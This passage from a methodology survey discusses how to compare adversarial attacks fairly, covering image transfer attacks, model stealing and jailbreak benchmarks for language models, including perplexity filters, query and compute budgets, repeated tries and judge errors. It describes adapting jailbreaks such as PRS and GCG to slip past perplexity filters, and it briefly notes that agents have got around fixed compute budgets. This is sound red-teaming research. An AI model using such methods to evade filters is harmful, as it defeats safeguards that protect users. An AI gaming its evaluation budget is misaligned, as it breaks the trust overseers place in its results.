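The shared benchmark does not solve the last problem, because it fixes the number of steps and does not report how much computation each attack uses. Some leading attacks also need a lot of preparation, such as retraining the surrogate (DRA) or training a generator (LTP). *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which covers attacks on models of network data such as citation links, reports computation better by timing the surrogate, pre-attack and attack stages separately.

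Even when attacks are tested under the same settings, the choice of baselines can mislead. Wang and colleagues name Everywhere Attack as the state of the art among targeted attacks that transform the input, with an average of 41.3%. But they also report a higher figure, 56.6%, for L2T, which they class as an untargeted method and include for reference.

### Attacks that can be stacked

Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks from different categories against each other, because an attacker can often use several together. Most of their tests outside the gradient-based category already combine methods by adding a new part to MI-FGSM, an older gradient-based attack. They don't benchmark further combinations, but they recommend studying how well methods from different categories work together.

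For attacks that can be stacked, it is more useful to measure how much each part adds when the other is already present. This takes four tests: the basic attack, the attack with each part alone, and the attack with both. In the shared benchmark, MI-FGSM averaged 38.3%, adding DIM's resizing raised that to 49.6%, and using VMI-FGSM's averaged gradients instead gave 52.7%. Resizing therefore added 11.3 points to the basic attack. If the two parts together reached 58%, resizing would add only 5.3 points to an attack that already averaged its gradients. The two parts would then overlap, perhaps because both keep the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

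All four versions should compute the same number of gradients. Otherwise the stacked version may win because it samples more points, which the simpler versions could also have done.

### Model stealing: grouping by what the attacker knows

Model-stealing attacks differ even more in their assumptions. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Few stated a threat model explicitly, so Oliynyk and colleagues inferred most of the threat models from the experiments, then grouped the attacks by three kinds of attacker knowledge.

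| Knowledge | Categories |
|---|---|
| Data | From the target's training distribution; from the same problem but a different distribution; unrelated images; no real images |
| Target's output | Labels; probabilities; explanations or gradients |
| Architecture | The copy uses the same one as the target; a different one |

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 groups. Within a group, evaluators compare attacks on effectiveness (the copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the target) and efficiency (the number of queries). No group contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter of the groups are empty, so few published attacks have closely comparable alternatives.

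Oliynyk and colleagues caution against comparing model-stealing attacks by how well adversarial examples transfer from the copied model to the target, because papers that measured this with PGD used perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.5, and larger perturbations transfer more easily. They also distinguish the query budget, the maximum number of queries an attacker may send, from the number the attack needs. An attack with a budget of 50,000 queries may stop improving after 20,000. Attacks that use no real images usually need millions of queries.

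Two attacks in the same group can still be unequal. The groups do not account for the knowledge in pretrained models, because most papers do not report whether the copy started from one.

The framework is also too strict in allowing comparisons only within a group. It does so because changing what the attacker knows can change the whole method, but an attack that needs less knowledge can still fairly be compared with one that needs more. Suya and colleagues' top-k comparison, for example, includes a label-only attack.

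Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing what each part of a multi-part attack contributes. For example, an attack that trains several copies should be compared with one that trains a single copy.

### A combined attack and its parts at equal total cost

Suppose an evaluator has white-box access to a classifier and 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly. The threat model allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and 2,000 passes per image. For each image, the evaluator runs attacks A and B separately, both starting from the original, and counts a success if either works.

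| Attack | Passes per image | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 |
| B | 1,000 | 440 |
| A and B, best result | 2,000 | 570 |
| A | 2,000 | 540 |
| B | 2,000 | 465 |

When both use 2,000 passes, the combination fools 30 more images than A, a gain of three percentage points. Compared with A at 1,000 passes, the gain appears to be 70 images, or seven points, because A fools 40 fewer images with half the passes.

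To check whether the difference is just luck, the evaluator compares the two attacks image by image. Suppose only the combination succeeds on 55 images, and only the longer run of A succeeds on 25. If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly once in a thousand comparisons.

Dividing the passes evenly may not be best. Scionis and colleagues build their ensembles by repeatedly adding passes where they raise average optimality most per extra pass. With 4,000 passes in total, their ℓ1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight of the 13 held-out models, and with 12,000 it did so on all 13.

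Choosing how to divide the passes between A and B is a form of tuning, so the single attack should be tuned equally. Suppose the evaluator tries ten divisions on a separate set of images and finds that 1,400 passes for A and 600 for B works best. On the 1,000 test images, this division fools the classifier on 580. The evaluator then runs ten trials of A alone on the same separate set and finds a better step size, which raises A's total on the test images from 540 to 575. This reduces the combination's advantage from 40 images to 5.

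## Comparing attacks on language models on equal terms

AttackBench can put every attack on the same scale by measuring how far each altered image is from its original. Jailbreaks have no such scale, and papers on them also differ in the number of attempts allowed, the amount of computation used and the criteria for success.

### Why a pixel norm has no counterpart in text

It is harder to limit how much an attacker changes the input for text than for images. A pixel's brightness can change by 1% without changing what a person sees, but a token can only be replaced or left alone. The number of replaced tokens is also a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning intact. A jailbreak also needs no particular starting text, since the attacker writes the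 whole prompt.

Some published jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, while others surround it with ordinary persuasive prose. Papers report different combinations of fluency, prompt length, number of queries and running time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared limit on how unusual the prompt's text may be.

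### A limit on unusual text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Some developers already use it to filter out nonsense prompts, usually with a neural network doing the calculation. Boreiko and colleagues use a much simpler model that counts pairs of adjacent tokens. They counted pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and forum posts. The probability that token w follows token v is

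P(w | v) = (times w follows v) / (times v appears),

with one added to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

The perplexity limit was set at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ten million windows of natural text, all kept out of the counts, fall below it. A prompt is within the limit only if every eight-token window in it is. If six of the seven token pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the window's perplexity is about 7,200, which is within the limit. If two of the pairs have a probability of one in a billion and the other five stay at one in a thousand, the perplexity is about 52,000, which exceeds it.

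The limit is the same for every target model, and an evaluator can see which pairs pushed a prompt over it. Counting longer sequences worked less well because most of them never appear, even in a trillion tokens.

This limit applies to the finished prompt, whereas a norm limits the prompt's distance from an original. The limit also depends on the language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions, 29% of the German ones and none of the Chinese ones, compared with 0.3% in English. To compare attacks in several languages, evaluators would need new counts, or at least new thresholds.

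### Filtering an attack and adapting it

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using the 300 requests in English. PRS and GCG search for effective tokens one at a time and tend to produce nonsense, while AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST were already designed to produce readable text. The table shows average success rates with no limit, with the limit applied to the finished prompts, and after Boreiko and colleagues changed each attack to search only among prompts within the limit.

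| Attack | No limit | Finished prompts filtered | Attack adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the mean of its results on the ten models. The paper prints 9%, which those results cannot produce.

Filtering the finished prompts puts PRS last, but adapting the attacks restores the original ranking, with PRS first. An evaluator who only filtered would conclude that readable prompts work best. The filtered results mostly reflect which attacks aimed for readable text from the start, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker who knew about the limit could do.

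Adapting attacks brings back the problem of unequal tuning. Boreiko and colleagues tried several adaptations of each attack and kept the best. Their early versions of PRS were weak, though, and they settled on the final one after talking to the attack's designers. The other attacks might also have improved with help from their designers.

The threshold matters as much as ε does for images. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests at the usual threshold. With a stricter threshold that only 95% of natural text would pass, it succeeded on at most about 25% in a smaller test of 50 requests.

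### Counting computation

Boreiko and colleagues also report the total FLOPs needed to produce each jailbreak, using the same formula as the Claudini experiments. They count every model the attack runs, including helper models and any judge model that decides whether a response is harmful.

A compute limit can make a defense look stronger than it is. When Boreiko and colleagues replaced the pair-counting filter with one that used Llama 2's own perplexity, the adapted PRS still succeeded on 62% of requests but needed 4.5 times as many FLOPs. An evaluator with a tight compute limit might have stopped the attack early and credited the neural filter with blocking it. The extra compute matters for estimating real-world risk, but it doesn't show that the filter stops determined attackers.

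The main flaw in this measure, which Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge, is that it omits the computation used to find ready-made prompts, so copying a working jailbreak from a website counts as zero FLOPs. PRS and AutoDAN both start from ready-made text, so the figures understate the computation behind them. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will probably train new models to resist known templates, which limits the templates' value. The two attacks' advantage may therefore shrink, but the existing comparison still favors them.

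Under the preservation test, a ready-made prompt should be listed under data. An evaluator could also divide the compute used to develop it among the requests it is used for. If finding a template took 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the attacker used it on 300 requests, each request's share would be 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The median PRS run on Llama 2 without any filter used about the same amount, so including this share would roughly double the reported compute.

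### Counting calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) limits the number of responses an attack may obtain from the target. Every black-box attack needs these responses, whereas only some use helper models. Providers also restrict access and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Anyone can count responses, even from a closed model whose FLOPs outsiders cannot know.

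The comparison covers 11 attacks, run under the same limits on five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Three attacks use fixed, hand-written templates, Best-of-N makes random changes to the request, and the other seven use a language model to write prompts. The table gives average success rates for five of the attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark.

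| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every shared call limit, but the order below it changes. Among the eight attacks without fixed templates, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. He and colleagues don't compare these rankings with those in the original papers, but their results show how much unequal limits could distort a comparison. Best-of-N with 100 calls is 33 points ahead of TAP with 10, but TAP is 7 points ahead when both have 10.

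CodeAttack, one of the template attacks, runs out of templates after eight calls. It still averaged 91.2%, more than any attack except ReNeLLM achieved with 100 calls. However, a call count leaves out the work of writing the templates, just as a FLOP count leaves out the work of writing a copied prompt. He et al. list this work among the things their measure omits.

Calls to the attacker's helper model are counted separately from calls to the target model. To reach a 60% success rate against the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request and an average of 17 helper calls. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls but 7 helper calls. An attacker who fears losing an account might prefer ReNeLLM, while one with little computing power might prefer PAIR. ReNeLLM also uses another model to check each rewritten prompt, and neither count includes those checks.

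### Keeping each paper's own settings

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. They used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 attacks into working code. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by 0.26 points on average, though individual gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. They ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, but kept the settings from each attack's own paper, including the number of attempts.

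Fang and colleagues reason that a single limit might force an attack to run in a way its designers never intended. Tests of PAIR show that this concern is real. Boreiko and colleagues ran PAIR in a standard configuration of 20 parallel conversations with three steps each, whereas He and colleagues allowed it up to 100 steps, each responding to the result of the previous one. That change may partly explain why PAIR improved slowly in the tests by He and colleagues.

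Fang and colleagues plot each attack's success rate against the average number of tokens it used per request. PAIR and GTA reached high success rates but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, whose success rates were competitive. Readers can see from the plot which attacks used many tokens, but not how well an attack that used few would have done with more attempts. Token counts are also an inconsistent measure of computation, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

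Jailbreak Foundry's approach is better for testing whether a published attack still works on a new model, while a shared limit is better for ranking attack methods, provided each attack can be reconfigured to suit it. In either case, a curve of success against calls is more useful than a single figure, because readers can look up the success rate at the limit they care about. The benchmark itself should enforce the limit, since agents have already found ways around a fixed compute budget.

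### What repeated attempts add

If every try has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 5%, twenty tries give 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36, or about 64%.

The formula is inaccurate when the success rate varies between requests. Suppose an attack works half the time on 10 requests out of 100 and never on the other 90. Its average success rate per try is 5%, for which the formula gives a 64% success rate after 20 tries, but the attack will have succeeded on only about 10% of the requests.

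Results in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) show how large this error can be. As a baseline, Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak, repeating each request up to a fixed number of times. The table compares their results for Llama 2 with a prediction calculated from the five-try result, assuming that all tries are independent and equally likely to succeed.

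| Tries per request | Measured success | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | 7% | 12% |
| 36 | 9% | 25% |
| 80 | 9% | 48% |

After the first few successes, more tries achieved almost nothing, presumably because the model refused the remaining requests nearly every time.

Earlier tries can also affect later ones. An attack that learns from refusals may do better on later tries, but those tries are useless if the provider has blocked the account. If the model always picks its most likely next token, repeating a prompt normally produces the same answer.

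Chouldechova and colleagues found that two settings with the same success rate per try can have very different success rates over many tries. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, on Llama 2 chat models. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success over 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised it from almost no chance to a small one on others, which is often enough over 49 tries. An evaluator therefore has to measure success over many tries directly.

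### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measure its quantity. Defining the quantity means stating what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, what the attacker has, and how to combine the results of several tries into one.

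A comparison by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They reported an 89% success rate for their method, which varies a model's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG. Their method drew eight responses at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to choose the best of the 392. GCG got one response to its final prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest letting GCG use 392 of the 500 prompts it produces as it runs.

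Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an evaluation of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but the unmodified requests only one. When Chouldechova's team sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

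That 83% is hard to reconcile with the 9% that Luo and Han measured after 80 tries. They used a lower temperature and a different judge, but the requests may also explain much of the gap, because many of those in the evaluation by Chu and colleagues were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A model that answers acceptable questions has not failed, so counting those answers as successful attacks violates the second condition.

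Judges cause errors too. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, then on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 50% on each of two models, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still differ. If the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If it recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 60%, so the first model looks much safer. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

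Allowing more attempts per request makes a false positive more likely. Boreiko and colleagues checked several judges against 2,000 responses they had labeled by hand, and the judge they used for their main results wrongly accepted 4% of failures. If such errors were independent, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%, of requests after 20 tries. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that correctly rejects one refusal will usually reject similar ones. Still, an evaluator who allows many tries should have people check a sample of the responses counted as successes.

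### Sharing a budget among the parts of a combined attack

Each attack in a best-of combination uses up tries. Suppose attack A succeeds on 5% of tries and attack B on 3%, with all tries independent and every request equally difficult. Twenty tries of A succeed on 64% of requests, and adding 20 tries of B raises this to about 80%. But 40 tries of A alone would reach 87%, so using the second 20 tries on A works better. As with the classifiers, the combination has to beat its best single attack with the same total number of tries.

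The result changes if the attacks work on different requests. Suppose A works half the time on one tenth of the requests, B works half the time on a different tenth, and neither works on the rest. Forty tries of A succeed on 10% of requests, while 20 tries of each succeed on about 20%. So combining jailbreaks is most useful when extra tries of a single one have stopped helping, as happened with plain requests to Llama 2.

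Luo and Han set a maximum number of queries per request and divide it among an attack's variants, so an attack with more variants gets fewer tries of each. With 36 queries, an attack with nine variants gets four tries per variant. The same rule would work for a combination of separate attacks. However, their maximum ranges from 5 to 80 across groups of attacks, so success rates from different groups are not comparable.

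He and colleagues tested their own combined attack, ReCode, with up to 20 calls to the target model per request. ReCode has a helper model rewrite the request, then randomly changes some characters, and finally wraps the result in a code-like format. The table shows average success rates on five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Attack | Maximum target calls | Average success |
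|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 20 | 81.0% |
| ReCode without random changes | 20 | 73.6% |
| ReCode without the code-like format | 20 | 65.0% |
| ReCode without rewriting | 5 | 27.2% |
| CodeAttack | 8 | 43.4% |
| Best-of-N | 20 | 18.0% |

ReCode beat the versions that also had 20 calls, so extra attempts cannot explain its lead over them. The random changes and the code-like format therefore each seem to help on average. The benefit of rewriting is less certain, because the version without it had only five fixed prompts to try. The parts don't help on every model. For example, removing the code-like format raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 46% to 57%.

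Unlike CodeAttack and Best-of-N, ReCode needs a helper model. It is a declared extension of both their threat models because He and colleagues report the helper and count its calls.

A judge is another added resource if the attack consults it while running, to decide which prompt to try next or which response to keep. It isn't one if only the evaluator uses it, to score the final results. Like a helper model, a judge used during the attack belongs under data, and running it belongs under cost. He and colleagues stop each attack at the first response that their evaluation judge accepts, and they leave judge calls out of both of their counts. An attacker could also tell when to stop by reading the responses, but an attack gets more help from a judge when it uses the scores to guide its search. If the evaluator scores the results with the same judge, the attack may also learn to exploit that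 judge's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues' method used a scoring model, separate from the final judge, to choose among its 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their tests that choosing with the judge instead would have raised success only modestly. But the scoring model and the judge had similar training, so an attacker with a cruder scoring model might do much worse. When a combined attack uses a judge to choose among 20 responses, the evaluator should also use that judge to choose among 20 responses from each component attack.
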